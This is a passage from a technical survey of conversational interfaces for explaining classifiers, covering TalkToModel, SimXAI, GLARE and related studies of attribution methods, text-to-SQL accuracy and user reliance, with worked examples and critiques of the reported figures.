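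The mushroom classifier from the first section is small enough to do this by hand. If all eight combinations of features are equally common, the average for "poisonous" is 3/8, or 0.375. For specimen m1, revealing the white gills raises it to 0.75, and revealing the foul smell next raises it to 1. The ring then adds nothing. If the ring comes first, though, it lowers the average to 0.25. Averaging over the six orders gives the first column below, and the same calculation for the other two labels gives the rest:

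| Feature of m1 | Towards "poisonous" | Towards "edible" | Towards "unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|
| White gills | +0.42 | 0 | −0.42 |
| Foul smell | +0.29 | −0.38 | +0.08 |
| Ring | −0.08 | +0.13 | −0.04 |

The first column differs from all three kinds of answer in the first section. The ring gets a score, although m1 would be poisonous with or without one. White gills score higher than the smell, although changing either would change m1's label. This is because the scores average over mushrooms unlike m1. They are correct as averages, but an answer template that calls white gills "the most important feature" could make the smell seem less necessary than it is.

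Someone who asks why m1 isn't edible would learn from the second column that the smell counts most heavily against that label, which is the right answer. The third column correctly shows the gills as the reason m1 isn't "unknown". For the three datasets that Slack and colleagues used, each classifier had only two labels, so the SHAP scores for one label are those for the other with the signs reversed.

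### A contest between attribution methods

LIME and SHAP can rank the features of the same input differently. Unless the user asks for a particular method, TalkToModel computes five attributions, four from LIME with different settings for what counts as a close copy and one from a fast approximation to SHAP. It then tests them on the classifier. If m marks the features that an attribution ranks highest, the test is:

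```
Fudge(m) = (1/N) Σₙ | f(x) − f(x + εₙ ⊙ m) |

Faith    = Fudge(top 1) + Fudge(top 2) + ... + Fudge(top K)
```

Here f(x) is the classifier's probability for input x, and εₙ is a small random disturbance that m confines to the marked features. For each attribution, TalkToModel disturbs the top feature 10,000 times and records the average size of the change in the prediction. It repeats this with the top two features, and so on up to half of the features, then selects the attribution with the highest total. If two totals are very close, it selects the attribution that changes less when the input changes slightly.

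This is a check on faithfulness to the classifier, which neither Riley and Sridharan's recurrent network nor the robot's learned rules had. However, it only picks the best of five candidates and sets no minimum score, so TalkToModel can still report a poor one. The published answers rank features without naming the method or its score.

Slack and colleagues tested the winners with two outside measures. On the diabetes data, disturbing the features that the winners ranked in the top half moved the prediction by 0.107 on average, compared with 0.083 for SHAP and about 0.07 for LIME. That comparison is close to circular, since the winners were chosen by almost the same criterion. The second measure, which disturbs the bottom half, is more informative. The prediction moved by only 0.006, compared with at least 0.020 for the other methods, so the features that the winners ranked low had less effect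 on the prediction. On the credit data, the winners were not significantly better than LIME on this second measure.

The small disturbances may also miss a decisive feature, because the diabetes classifier is a boosted tree, whose output changes in steps. A patient's glucose could be decisive but so far from the nearest step that a small disturbance would not change the output. The test would then give no credit to an attribution that ranked glucose first.

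### The figures from 2022

To test the parser, Slack and colleagues wrote 50 questions for each dataset and paid online workers to reword them. After discarding poor rewordings, they had about 200 questions on credit, 190 on diabetes and 146 on reoffending. The largest T5 model produced exactly the right query for 63.5%, 76.8% and 66.4% of them. On questions that needed a combination of operations missing from its training examples, it got only 44.6%, 51.2% and 24.1% right. GPT-J, a larger model, got no more than 45% right on any dataset when it had only a few examples to imitate. Language models have since improved so much that these figures are mainly of historical interest.

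The user study compared TalkToModel with a point-and-click dashboard. The participants were 45 health workers, nearly all with no experience of machine learning, and 13 machine-learning professionals. Each answered five questions with each interface:

| | Dashboard | TalkToModel |
|---|---|---|
| Health workers: answers that were correct | 66.1% | 91.8% |
| Professionals: answers that were correct | 62.5% | 100% |
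| Median time per question | 158.8 s | 76.3 s |

The percentages exclude questions that people marked "could not determine", which they did about twice as often or more with the dashboard as with TalkToModel. Among the health workers, 73% said they would be more likely to use TalkToModel in future, compared with only 54% of the professionals. One professional preferred to look at the data directly rather than get an answer within seconds.

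A typical question was whether glucose was more important than age for the prediction on data point 49. Participants answered correctly if they found the ranking the software reported, whether or not that ranking was true of the classifier. The study therefore shows that TalkToModel makes its results easy to retrieve.

Two questions about the most important features for a single prediction accounted for nearly half of the health workers' errors with the dashboard. Slack and colleagues attribute these errors to the number of steps the questions required. But the dashboard relies on SHAP and may have ranked some features differently from the method that TalkToModel had selected. If so, some people may have read the screen correctly and still been marked wrong.

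### InterroLang and XAGENT

*InterroLang* (Feldhus, Wang and colleagues, 2023) adapted TalkToModel to text classifiers, such as one that labels tweets as offensive or not. Its attributions score words instead of columns, and it can show similar examples or alter a text until the label changes. A small trained component recognises which operation the user wants, and a second one picks out details such as the number of the example. If a necessary detail is missing, or several operations seem equally likely, InterroLang asks the user. The parser parsed 79 to 84% of the questions that participants typed in the user study correctly.

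InterroLang also let a language model write some of the answers. The model receives the text and the classifier's label and composes a reason for the label, without any information about how the classifier works. Six people, four of them authors of the article, tried to guess the classifier's labels from different kinds of explanation. They were right 95% of the time with these reasons, compared with 91% for word attributions and 85% for altered texts. But a sentence that calls a tweet insulting practically reveals the label "offensive", whatever words the classifier relied on, so a made-up reason can do very well on this test.

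XAGENT, also from 2023, matches questions to a hand-picked bank of phrases and follows a fixed plan for the dialogue. In *SIMXAI*, Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026), a group that includes XAGENT's creators, show one of its weaknesses. A user asks for a prediction, learns that the applicant will not get the loan, and types "Why?". XAGENT replies that it isn't sure it understood and offers a list of questions to choose from, though almost any person would have known what the user meant.

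### One language model and eleven functions

Nguyen and colleagues published SimXAI in October 2026. It replaces the parser, dialogue rules and answer templates of this kind of system with a single language model, and keeps the classifier and explanation methods unchanged. The language model has 8 billion parameters and no extra training for the task.

The language model chooses from 11 functions, which Nguyen and colleagues based on a published bank of questions that people ask about AI systems. One function returns the prediction. Others explain why the classifier made it, why it did not give an expected label, what change would produce another label, and what would happen under a change the user proposes. The rest cover the classifier as a whole, its accuracy, its data and the meaning of its outputs. Each has a short description in English that tells the language model when to use it and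 what details it needs. For every question, SimXAI goes through this loop:

1. Decide whether the question needs a function. If not, answer from the language model's general knowledge.
2. Choose a function and fill in its details from the question and the conversation so far.
3. If a required detail is missing, search the earlier conversation for it. If it isn't there, ask the user, and repeat until nothing is missing.
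4. Run the function and write an answer from the result.

Suppose a user starts a conversation about loans by asking, "How could this applicant get a different decision?" The function that suggests how to change a label needs an applicant as input, and the user hasn't specified one, so SimXAI asks which applicant they mean. When the user replies "number 12", SimXAI runs the function and puts the suggested changes into words. If the user then asks, "And why not approved?", SimXAI can find both the applicant and the expected label in the conversation, so it doesn't need to ask.

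The loop checks whether a detail is present but doesn't check whether it is right. If the language model wrongly takes "this applicant" to be number 11, SimXAI won't ask the user about it, because no detail is missing. SimXAI also doesn't always require a contrast. The why-not function requires the label the user expected, but the function for changing a label treats the target as optional. With more than two labels, a user who leaves out the target may learn how to reach a label of no interest, like the mushroom hunter who asks about "edible" and is told about "unknown".

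Step 1 carries a different risk. General questions such as "What is a false positive?" need no function, but if the language model mistakes a question about the classifier for one of these, its answer will not be based on any function's result.

Each of the 11 functions concerns either a single input or the whole classifier, so none handles the question about people over thirty, which TalkToModel's grammar covers. A programmer could add such a function by writing its code and a description, without retraining anything.

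### What the tests of SimXAI measured

Nguyen and colleagues tested separately whether SimXAI picks the right function and whether its answers match what the function returned:

| Test | Size | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Right function, single questions | 462 questions | 86% |
| Right function, short dialogues | 26 questions in 10 dialogues | 88% |
| Right function, long dialogues on sentiment | 40 questions in 4 dialogues | 92.5% |
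| Right function, long dialogues on heart rate | 31 questions in 4 dialogues | 96% |
| Answer faithful to the result, sentiment | 71 pairs across both subjects | 93.6% |
| Answer faithful to the result, heart rate | (included in the 71) | 91.5% |

SimXAI's 86% measures only whether the system chose the right function, so a system that ran that function on the wrong patient would still get full credit. TalkToModel's 63.5 to 76.8% measures whether the entire query was right, including every value, so the two scores are not directly comparable.

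Nguyen and colleagues suggest that scores rise with the length of the dialogue because context helps the language model identify what the user wants. The samples are too small to establish that. With 26 questions, a result of 88% is compatible with a true rate from about 71% to 96%. The long dialogues also came from a different source, GPT-5.1, which was given the list of functions in some cases, so those questions were likely to suit the functions. Five members of the research group rated the realism of the dialogues 3.75 out of 5 on average.

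The faithfulness figures of 93.6% and 91.5% can't both come from dividing 71 pairs between the two subjects. They would fit 47 pairs for each subject, with 44 and 43 faithful answers, so either the total or the percentages may be wrong. Either way, roughly one answer in 14 was unfaithful to its result. Each answer got only a yes or no, so the score doesn't distinguish a small unsupported remark from a wrong label.

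To see what SimXAI changes for users, Nguyen and colleagues connected it to TalkToModel's diabetes classifier and explanation methods, and compared this version with the original. Thirty people with no special training used both, in random order, to answer nine questions with each:

| | Original TalkToModel | With SimXAI |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, leaving out "unable to answer" | 59.0% | 92.1% |
| Correct, counting "unable to answer" as wrong | 53.3% | 84.1% |
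| Turns in the conversation | 12.4 | 10.0 |
| Time in the conversation | 7.4 min | 5.8 min |

Both differences in accuracy were highly significant, and 24 of the 30 participants preferred SimXAI.

TalkToModel's 59.0% is far below the 91.8% that health workers achieved with it in 2022, but the participants and questions differed. The 2022 questions each named the patient or group in full, while some of the 2026 questions were deliberately written to depend on an earlier one, as in "How about this patient's BMI?" TalkToModel handles such follow-ups badly, so the study concentrated on the weakness SimXAI was meant to fix. However, people often ask follow-up questions, and it would have been odd to leave them out.

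As in 2022, an answer was correct if it matched the software's output. Several questions asked only for facts about the data, such as the highest value of a feature. The result is more directly a measure of how well people can get information out of the system, though Nguyen and colleagues describe it as better understanding of the classifier.

### Template wording against language-model wording

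Nguyen and colleagues concede that rules and templates preserve the returned result as well as any design can, but their comparison rates SimXAI's faithfulness as "high", the same as the older systems. A gap of 6 to 9 percentage points seems too large for them to share a rating. If errors were independent, a conversation with ten such answers would contain at least one unfaithful answer about half the time.

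Templates also contain mistakes, such as the "because" that should have been "if" in Finzel and colleagues' general explanations, but a programmer can correct each one permanently. SimXAI's mistakes are scattered across its answers, and a user who sees only the finished sentence can't tell which answers contain one.

Exact wording is of little use, however, if the system turns the user's question into the wrong query. Nguyen and colleagues give an example in which a user asks TalkToModel what would happen if a patient's glucose were 50, and then asks, "What if it was 105?" TalkToModel leaves glucose at 50, sets the patient's BMI to 105 and predicts diabetes. SimXAI correctly sets glucose to 105 and predicts no diabetes.

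TalkToModel's template repeats the parsed query along with the result, which exposes parser errors. Here the answer mentions a glucose of 50 and a BMI of 105, so an attentive user can see what went wrong and rephrase the question. The user has no such clue when a language model writes an unfaithful sentence, unless the interface also displays what the function returned.

For questions like those in the study, SimXAI is clearly the better choice. Its users gave 227 correct answers, compared with 138 from TalkToModel's users, and a misreported result in one answer out of 14 would cancel only a small part of that gain. TalkToModel could be the better choice where a single misreported label could do serious harm, such as in a hospital.

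The study replaced both the parser and the answer templates with a language model, but a designer could make only the first change. The follow-up questions succeed because a language model interprets them, while the unfaithful answers arise when it puts the result into words. Using a language model to interpret questions and templates to word the answers might keep most of the benefit without the unfaithful answers, though Nguyen and colleagues did not test this combination. The answers would be somewhat less fluent, and a programmer would have to write a template for each of the 11 functions.

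*Explainability Assistant* (Krjutškov, Barbu and colleagues, 2026) also replaces TalkToModel's grammar with functions that a language model selects. The system runs these functions on its own server and doesn't have to send the results back to the language model. Before running them, it shows the user which functions were selected and a sentence describing what it will do, so the user can catch a misreading of the question, as TalkToModel's templates also allow.

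Krjutškov and colleagues also show that accuracy depends heavily on the language model. On two overlapping sets of 100 questions about energy forecasts, Gemini 2.5 Flash chose exactly the right functions and details 93 to 94% of the time, compared with 74 to 79% for GPT-5-mini and Llama 3.3. Nguyen and colleagues tested SimXAI with a single small model, and a stronger one would probably be better at both choosing functions and reporting results.

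None of these changes makes the attribution more accurate. SimXAI reports whatever the explanation method returns, and Nguyen and colleagues state that their faithfulness score does not measure whether that method describes the classifier correctly. SimXAI can benefit from the comparison between LIME and SHAP when it runs on top of TalkToModel, but it may have no such check on top of another system. If an attribution wrongly ranked age above glucose, SimXAI could report the ranking perfectly, and a study participant could repeat it and get full marks.

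### Whether conversation improves decisions

People often consult a classifier in order to make a decision of their own, and they need to recognise when it is wrong. He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, tested this with 306 people and a classifier that was right about 70% of loan applications. Each person judged ten applicants, first alone and then with the classifier's prediction. Some people got no explanation. Others could explore five kinds of explanation through a dashboard, a chat with fixed choices, or a chat with GPT-4:

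| | No explanation | Dashboard | Fixed chat | GPT-4 chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final decisions that were correct | 62% | 65% | 67% | 63% |
| Switched when they were wrong and the classifier was right | 35% | 50% | 60% | 48% |
| Held firm when they were right and the classifier was wrong | 57% | 29% | 23% | 11% |

The differences in correct decisions were not significant, but the explanations made people more willing to follow the classifier, including when it was wrong. In the last row, every interface was significantly worse than no explanation, and the GPT-4 chat was significantly worse than the dashboard. The difference between the two chats was not significant, so the experiment doesn't prove that replacing fixed choices with a language model makes over-reliance worse. A fifth group, whose fixed chat prompted them to compare the explanations with their own reasons, did no better.

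People who chatted with GPT-4 were also the worst at naming the features that mattered, though He and colleagues defined those as the ones SHAP ranked highest. The researchers suspect an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people overestimate how well they understand after receiving an explanation. A simpler reason attributions might not help people catch mistakes is that they show how much weight the classifier gave each feature, and the attribution reads just as fluently when the prediction is wrong. To notice the error, a person has to know enough about lending to see that the weights are bad.

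SimXAI's study could not have detected this problem, because its participants never had to decide whether to overrule the classifier. The 92.1% is therefore compatible with He and colleagues' 11%. A conversation can make it much easier to learn what a classifier predicts and which features it seems to use, while also making people less likely to doubt the classifier.

Written explanations can have a similar effect without any conversation. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, gave 320 people a language model's predictions about incomes and school results. Three of the four groups also saw a reason the model had written for each prediction. The reasons did not improve people's accuracy. People given neutral reasons followed the predictions more often than people given none, and a follow-up analysis found that this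 reliance grew at least as much on wrong predictions as on right ones. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the rate at which people followed correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%, but people overruled wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without (40.0%). This gain is not evidence that explanations help people tell good advice from bad.

Other experiments are more favourable. In *Conversational Explanations*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked 60 people to pick the most accurate of three image classifiers, using only attributions that highlighted parts of each picture. Some people then discussed the attributions with a language model trained for the purpose, some used a version without that training, and the rest studied the attributions alone for 15 minutes. Those who talked to the trained model improved most. Zhang and colleagues had selected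 pictures for which the better classifiers had more sensible attributions, so anyone who learned to read the attributions could find the right answer. They warn that attributions don't always reflect how a classifier works. The experiment shows that conversation can teach people to read attributions, which is useful when the attributions are sound.

The clearest improvement in decisions comes from a different kind of task, answering reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered these questions with help from an AI model that was right 60% of the time. Those who also read explanations by a language model got 72.5% right, compared with 48.5% for those who saw only the AI model's answers. They recovered from the AI model's mistakes more often than any other group, but only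 47.5% of the time.

The explanations may have worked better here because people could check them. Someone who reads an argument about a passage can check it against the passage. A loan officer who reads that credit history mattered most to the classifier can judge whether that is a good reason, but can confirm that it was the classifier's reason only by asking the same system more questions.

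## GLARE and questions put to a database of explanations

TalkToModel computes an explanation when someone asks for one. GLARE, an interface that researchers at Oregon State University released in June 2026, instead looks up precomputed explanations in a relational database. It works with image classifiers, such as one that labels photographs as bedrooms, living rooms or streets. Because the database holds explanations for many pictures, users can ask which objects usually matter when the classifier labels a picture "bedroom", as well as why it labelled one particular picture as it did. A small language model translates the question into SQL, the database runs the query, and GLARE returns a sentence with statistics, a chart and a few of the pictures that the statistics summarise.

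### Finding the objects that are enough

Vasu, Raffa and Tadepalli (2026), in *Local-to-Global Logical Explanations for Deep Vision Models*, describe how to make explanations of this kind. They start with pictures in which people or software have outlined the objects, and look for small sets of objects that are enough for the label. To test a set S, they blur everything outside it and run the classifier again. The set is sufficient if the score for the label stays at 95% or more of its original value:

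```
f_y(x_S) ≥ 0.95 × f_y(x)
```

Here x is the picture, x_S is the same picture with only the objects in S left sharp, and f_y is the classifier's score for label y. A sufficient set is minimal if no smaller set inside it is sufficient.

A picture with 20 objects has more than a million possible sets, so Vasu and colleagues use beam search, which follows up only the most promising candidates. Take an invented picture b1, which contains a bed, a wall, a lamp and a rug. The classifier labels it "bedroom" with a score of 8.0, so a set has to score at least 7.6. The search starts from a fully blurred picture and adds one object at a time:

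| Round | Scores | Sets that pass | Kept for the next round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | bed 7.1, wall 5.0, lamp 2.2, rug 1.9 | none | bed; wall; lamp |
| 2 | bed + wall 7.8, bed + lamp 7.7, bed + rug 7.3, wall + lamp 5.6, wall + rug 5.4, lamp + rug 2.5 | bed + wall; bed + lamp | bed + rug; wall + lamp; wall + rug |

In this picture, any larger set that passes contains one of the two passing pairs, so the program discards it. The explanation of b1 is therefore "bed and wall, or bed and lamp". In the real pictures, a minimal set typically had about three objects.

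Vasu and colleagues then combine the sets from many pictures into a summary of each label. Their program repeatedly picks the set that explains the most pictures not yet explained. For "bedroom", the sets that account for at least 3% of the pictures are:

```
bed (26%)              or  wall and bed (25%)   or  wall and background (7%)
or wall and sofa (5%)  or  wall (4%)            or  wall and floor and bed (3%)
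```

The entries "bed" and "wall and bed" describe different pictures, because "wall and bed" is minimal only where the bed alone was not enough. "Bed" therefore doesn't make "wall and bed" redundant here, although it would in ordinary logic. The percentages for "bed", "wall and bed" and "wall and floor and bed" don't overlap, so the bed belongs to a minimal set in at least 54% of the bedrooms.

The summary doesn't mention lamps, so someone who wants to know about them has to go back to the individual explanations. GLARE lets them do this without knowing SQL.

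### Two questions in SQL

GLARE's example pictures show which objects the explanations mark as important, with the value 1. A simplified schema for that information, with invented names, needs two tables:

```
images(image_id, label)
marks(image_id, object, value)
```

For b1, the second table would give the bed, the wall and the lamp the value 1 and the rug the value 0. The question "In how many bedrooms did the bed matter?" then becomes:

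```sql
SELECT COUNT(*)
FROM images AS i JOIN marks AS m ON m.image_id = i.image_id
WHERE i.label = 'bedroom' AND m.object = 'bed' AND m.value = 1;
```

"Do sofas matter more often in living rooms or in bedrooms?" needs percentages, since the database may hold more pictures of one than of the other:

```sql
SELECT i.label, 100.0 * COUNT(m.object) / COUNT(*) AS share
FROM images AS i LEFT JOIN marks AS m
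     ON m.image_id = i.image_id AND m.object = 'sofa' AND m.value = 1
WHERE i.label IN ('living room', 'bedroom')
GROUP BY i.label;
```

The LEFT JOIN keeps pictures in which no sofa mattered, so they count towards the total. In both queries, "bedroom" means a picture that the classifier labelled "bedroom", which could be a misclassified hotel lobby.

### What the language model learned

GLARE's designers wrote a program that generates questions paired with the correct SQL. The questions cover 24 kinds of query, including percentages, rankings, objects that matter together, and comparisons between labels. They then fine-tuned several small language models on these examples. Their main model was Google's Gemma 2 9B, released in 2024. The model writes the SQL itself, but the tests suggest that it rarely departs from the patterns it learned, so the 24 kinds of query work much like question templates.

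A query counted as correct if it returned the same result as a reference query:

| Test set | Correct |
|---|---|
| 500 new questions, nearly all of the 24 familiar kinds | 95.2% |
| Familiar kinds of question about a new database | 89.6% |
| 182 questions that put familiar queries in unfamiliar words | 45.1% |
| 118 questions that need a form of SQL absent from training | 19.5% |

On the first set, a baseline of hand-written patterns got 74.4%. The language model did substantially better, though the baseline's score depends on how many patterns its designers were willing to write. The model made 24 errors, about 18 of them on questions about combinations of objects, where it was right only 49% of the time. These questions require queries that join a table to itself several times. They are also the closest to the original explanations, which are combinations of objects.

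The new database came from another collection of pictures, with 166 objects instead of 150 and different scene labels. The model needed only a list of the new names. Reaching 89.6% without retraining is a real advance, because designers of earlier systems had to revise a dictionary or retrain a parser when the subject changed.

The designers also altered the wording of familiar questions. With spelling mistakes, the model answered 79.6% correctly and the patterns 48.7%. With synonyms, the figures were 89.3% and 72.0%. The patterns did better than the model when the grammar changed (84.3% against 67.9%), because they match key words and ignore sentence structure. Both did poorly when words were missing, as in "top chair classroom", with the model answering 42.6% of such questions correctly and the patterns 39.9%.

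### Queries that run but answer another question

The results for unfamiliar wording varied greatly. The model correctly answered 90% of questions with nested clauses and 70% of those with a simple negation, but only 12% of informal questions (4 out of 34). It failed all ten comparative questions and all seven with a double negation. Seven is a small sample, but designers of an interface for non-programmers should expect informal wording.

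Among the questions that needed new forms of SQL, the model correctly answered all 20 that required chaining familiar filters or matching part of a name, but only 3 of the other 98. It failed, for example, on every question that required ranking rows within groups or applying an if–then condition.

Of the 300 queries in these two sets, 298 (99.3%) ran, but 193 of those returned a wrong result and 105 the right one. GLARE's designers explain that the model falls back on the closest template it has learned instead of writing invalid SQL, which they call "graceful degradation".

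When a model misreads a question but still produces a valid query, the database runs the query anyway, which is worse for the user than a crash. Suppose the bed mattered in 54% of bedrooms, and someone asks, "In what share of bedrooms is it untrue that the bed didn't matter?" The correct answer is 54%, but a model that has learned only single negations might count the bedrooms in which the bed didn't matter, and the user could read, "That is true of 46% of bedrooms." An error message would have prompted the user to rephrase the question, but this answer gives them no reason to.

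The designers' automatic checks would not catch the mistake. The designers confirmed that no result contained an impossible value, such as a negative count or a percentage above 100, but 46% is a possible value. They also found that different wordings of the same question led to the same result in 94.1% of cases, but consistent results can still be wrong because a model can misread every wording in the same way.

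The designers criticise the hand-written patterns because a word missing from their list of synonyms can silently lead to an incorrect template. The language model can also choose an incorrect template silently, though it does so less often than the patterns on familiar questions.

A larger model of the same family would not solve the problem. The versions of Gemma 2 with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters got 30.3%, 35.0% and 34.3% of the 300 unfamiliar questions right. Training on more kinds of query would help. A frontier model of late 2026 would almost certainly help too, since it has been trained on far more SQL than GLARE's generator can produce. But frontier models also write runnable queries for questions they should have challenged.

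### When to refuse

Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PremiseSQL*, tested 16 recent models on 1,800 flawed questions about databases and the 1,800 sound questions from which they had made them. A question could be ambiguous, contradict itself, or ask about something the database does not contain. Each model received every question with three different instructions:

| Instruction | Flaws the models recognised | Sound questions for which they wrote SQL |
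|---|---|---|
| Write SQL for this question | 31.9% | 98.8% |
| The question may contain errors | 67.2% | 90.3% |
| The question is flawed | 93.1% | 52.3% |

The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, recognised only 49.2% of the flaws with the plain instruction. The models usually failed by making an unstated assumption. For example, a model might take "person with id 5" to mean an actor because the database has a table of actors. The last instruction is false for the sound questions, but many models answered as if it were true.

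The mild warning is the most useful of the three, at least with the right model. With it, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview recognised 70.6% of the flaws and still wrote SQL for 99.5% of the sound questions. Across all the models given this warning, however, the recognition rate was 92.3% for questions that contradicted the database's structure but only 24.2% for ambiguous ones. In GLARE, a model with this warning would probably object to a question about the price of a sofa. It could easily miss the ambiguity in "Does the bed matter most in bedrooms?", which could mean either that the bed matters more than other objects in bedrooms or that it matters more in bedrooms than in other rooms.

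GLARE's double negations are legitimate questions that its model can't translate, unlike Lin and colleagues' questions, which are themselves flawed. To refuse them, the model would have to detect that it can't translate them. *LatentRefusal* (2026) describes the fault that results when a model doesn't refuse as "executable but semantically unfaithful SQL", and warns that instructions to refuse when unsure can fail precisely when the model is making something up.

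A stricter parser can avoid relying on the model's judgement. *Towards a Theory of Natural Language Interfaces to Databases* (Popescu, Etzioni and Kautz, 2003) describes PRECISE, a program that accepts a question only if it can match every meaningful word to a different element of the database. In "What are the HP jobs on a Unix system?", "HP" could be a company or a computing platform. PRECISE matches it to the company, because "Unix" can only be the platform and a question may use each column only once. If no complete match exists, the program prompts the user to reword the question.

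PRECISE could handle about 80% of several hundred students' questions, and it translated all of those correctly. Popescu and colleagues argue that users will forgive a request to rephrase but not a wrong answer, such as being told that a restaurant is open on a Sunday when it is closed. Under their rule, someone who asked GLARE for a bed's "slice of the pie" would have to find another word for "percentage". GLARE's model handled synonyms better, so applying the rule to every question would lose that advantage. A designer could apply it only to words that change the logic of a question, such as "not", "unless" and "twice", and have the system ask for a rewording if nothing in the SQL corresponds to them.

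Many systems check only whether the SQL runs. The program in *Query Carefully* (2025), which answers questions about a cancer database, lets its language model reply "unanswerable question". If a query fails, the program sends the model the error message and asks for a correction, up to three times. But a query that runs and answers the wrong question never triggers a correction.

### Putting the query back into words

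GLARE could also let users catch a misreading, as TalkToModel does by repeating the parsed query in its answers. The idea dates back to at least 1974, when Edgar Codd described Rendezvous, a database interface that would not run a query until the user agreed with its interpretation of the question.

Showing the SQL is not enough for GLARE's intended users, who may not be able to read it. *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases* (2025) also cites evidence that users struggle to find errors in generated SQL, especially in complex queries. *SQLucid* (2024) presents an interface that explains each step of a query in plain language, shows the intermediate results and lets the user edit the explanation. In its user studies, people completed significantly more tasks correctly than with existing interfaces, and felt more confident.

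One line above each GLARE answer, stating what the query computed, would let users catch most misread questions. For the double negation example, it would read, "Counted: bedrooms in which the bed was not important," and the user could see at once that this was the opposite of what they asked. A program has to produce this line from the SQL, because a language model writing it from the question might simply repeat the user's words and hide the mistake. Templates could be enough, since there are only 24 kinds of query.

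A paraphrase has an advantage over refusal here because it doesn't depend on the model detecting its own failure. But the user has to read it, and a long paraphrase of a complex query would be almost as hard to check as the SQL. I expect most GLARE queries to be short enough to avoid this problem.

### Sculptures in 15 living rooms

GLARE's worked example is the question "In living room, what objects appear with sculpture?" The answer is that sculptures appear most often with walls (80% of the time), then sofas (60%). The database held 15 living rooms with a sculpture, and the wall counted in 12 of them and the sofa in 9.

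The wording changes the meaning of the result. All 15 rooms presumably have walls, but the query searched the explanations, so the 80% must be the share of pictures in which a wall mattered to the classifier. A more accurate sentence would be "In 12 of the 15 living rooms where a sculpture mattered to the classifier, a wall mattered too." This version also shows how few pictures there were. If the 15 were a random sample, the true share for walls could be from about 55% to 93%.

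The counts also seem to merge separate explanations. The ten objects on GLARE's list appear 58 times in total across 15 pictures, or nearly four times per picture, not counting the sculpture. Vasu and colleagues' minimal sets usually contain about three objects in total, so GLARE has probably pooled several sets from each picture. Pooling would make the lamp and the wall in picture b1 "appear together", although no minimal set contains both. Numbering the sets in an extra column of the `marks` table would keep them separate.

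A count, however well worded, describes what the classifier tends to need, not why it labelled a particular picture "living room". To explain that label, the user needs the minimal sets for that picture, which a database can also store and return. These sets can differ from the general pattern. Beds matter in most bedrooms, but a user might be looking at one of the 4% in which the wall alone was enough.

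Counts for a single label also lack a point of comparison. If walls matter in 80% of all living rooms, a similar figure for living rooms with sculptures doesn't show that sculptures make a difference. Walls also can't explain why the classifier chooses "living room" rather than "bedroom" if they matter equally often in bedrooms. GLARE's comparisons between labels are more useful for that question because they can find objects that matter for one label but not the other.

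The same set of objects can explain pictures with different labels, so Vasu and colleagues also produce an ordered list of rules, in which the first rule that fits a picture determines its label. One rule gives "dining room" for a window, a table and a chair, and another gives "living room" for a window, a sofa and a rug. On new pictures of scenes, the list agreed with VGG-19, a convolutional network, 73.5% of the time and with a vision transformer, a newer type of network, 75.7% of the time. For pictures of objects divided into parts, agreement was only 50.3% and 53.5%.

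Vasu and colleagues say that the best of these results corresponds to explaining about 85% of the classifier's behaviour, because the classifier is only about 90% accurate. That adjustment seems mistaken, because the list's score already measures agreement with the classifier, even where the classifier is wrong, so the figure should stay at 75.7%.

### What the fidelity scores measure

Vasu and colleagues use two scores to check the explanations against the classifier. Each is a ratio of the classifier's score for an altered picture to its score for the original:

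```
Fidelity+ = score with all the explanatory objects removed / original score
Fidelity− = score with only one explanatory set kept       / original score
```

If the explanations name the objects that matter, removing them should ruin the score, so a low Fidelity+ is good. Keeping one set should preserve the score, so a high Fidelity− is good. The averages were:

| Pictures and classifier | Fidelity+ | Fidelity− |
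|---|---|---|
| Scenes, VGG-19 | 0.113 | 0.992 |
| Scenes, vision transformer | 0.314 | 1.029 |
| Object parts, VGG-19 | 0.219 | 0.961 |
| Object parts, vision transformer | 0.339 | 0.955 |

These directions are easy to misread. *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2020) defines Fidelity+ as the change in the prediction after removal, so a higher value is better, and *Efficient GNN Explanation via Learning Removal-based Attribution* (2023) likewise treats a lower Fidelity− as better. A reader used to those definitions would think 0.113 is a poor result, but it means the classifier lost almost 89% of its score.

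The Fidelity− results are good but unsurprising, because the search accepts a set only if it preserves 95% of the score. Values near 1 mainly confirm that this carries over to new pictures. Values can exceed 1 because blurring can remove an object that counted against the label.

Fidelity+ is more informative, since the search doesn't select for it. On scenes, VGG-19 kept only 11% of its score without the explanatory objects, but the vision transformer kept 31%, so the transformer must have relied partly on something the explanations leave out. Fidelity+ can still be misleading. *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (2023) reports a test in which the usual Fidelity+ gave its best value to an explanation from which the researchers had removed half of the correct parts.

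Both scores also depend on the blurring. A blurred bed is still a large pale shape in the middle of a room, and the classifier may recognise it. This could be why "wall" was a sufficient explanation for some bedrooms. Under the strict definition of a sufficient reason, which *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025) also sets out, the classifier would have to label any picture with that wall a bedroom, whatever else the picture contained. Vasu and colleagues test only one alternative, the blurred version of the same room. They also measure only the score for "bedroom" and don't check whether another label now scores higher.

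Blurring can also cause the opposite error. A classifier trained on sharp photographs may respond strangely to a mostly blurred picture, so its score could fall even if the blurred objects didn't matter. Vasu and colleagues acknowledge this problem and plan to use software that replaces an object with a plausible background. If that changes which sets pass the test, the counts in a database like GLARE's will change even though the classifier has not.

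## What people ask and which questions have no template

When familiar questions were worded in unfamiliar ways, GLARE's model answered fewer than half of them correctly, and its tests included only questions its designers had thought of. Other researchers have collected questions first and then worked out which ones a system could answer. Many of these questions have little to do with why a classifier chose a label. People also ask where the data came from, how often the system is wrong, and what it would do in a different case.

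### A question bank from product designers

Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, started with existing explanation methods and listed the questions each could answer. They added questions about the training data, the output and the system's performance, which gave nine categories in all. Then they interviewed 20 people who worked on the design of AI products at IBM. Each person first listed the questions users ask, then went through the categories on a set of cards.

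The interviews produced 170 user questions, and the categories covered 124 (73%) of them. Liao and colleagues set aside another 22 as specific to one product, such as a request to summarise an article. The remaining 24 included questions about how the system changes over time, why it uses a particular feature, what a technical term means, and what results other people have had.

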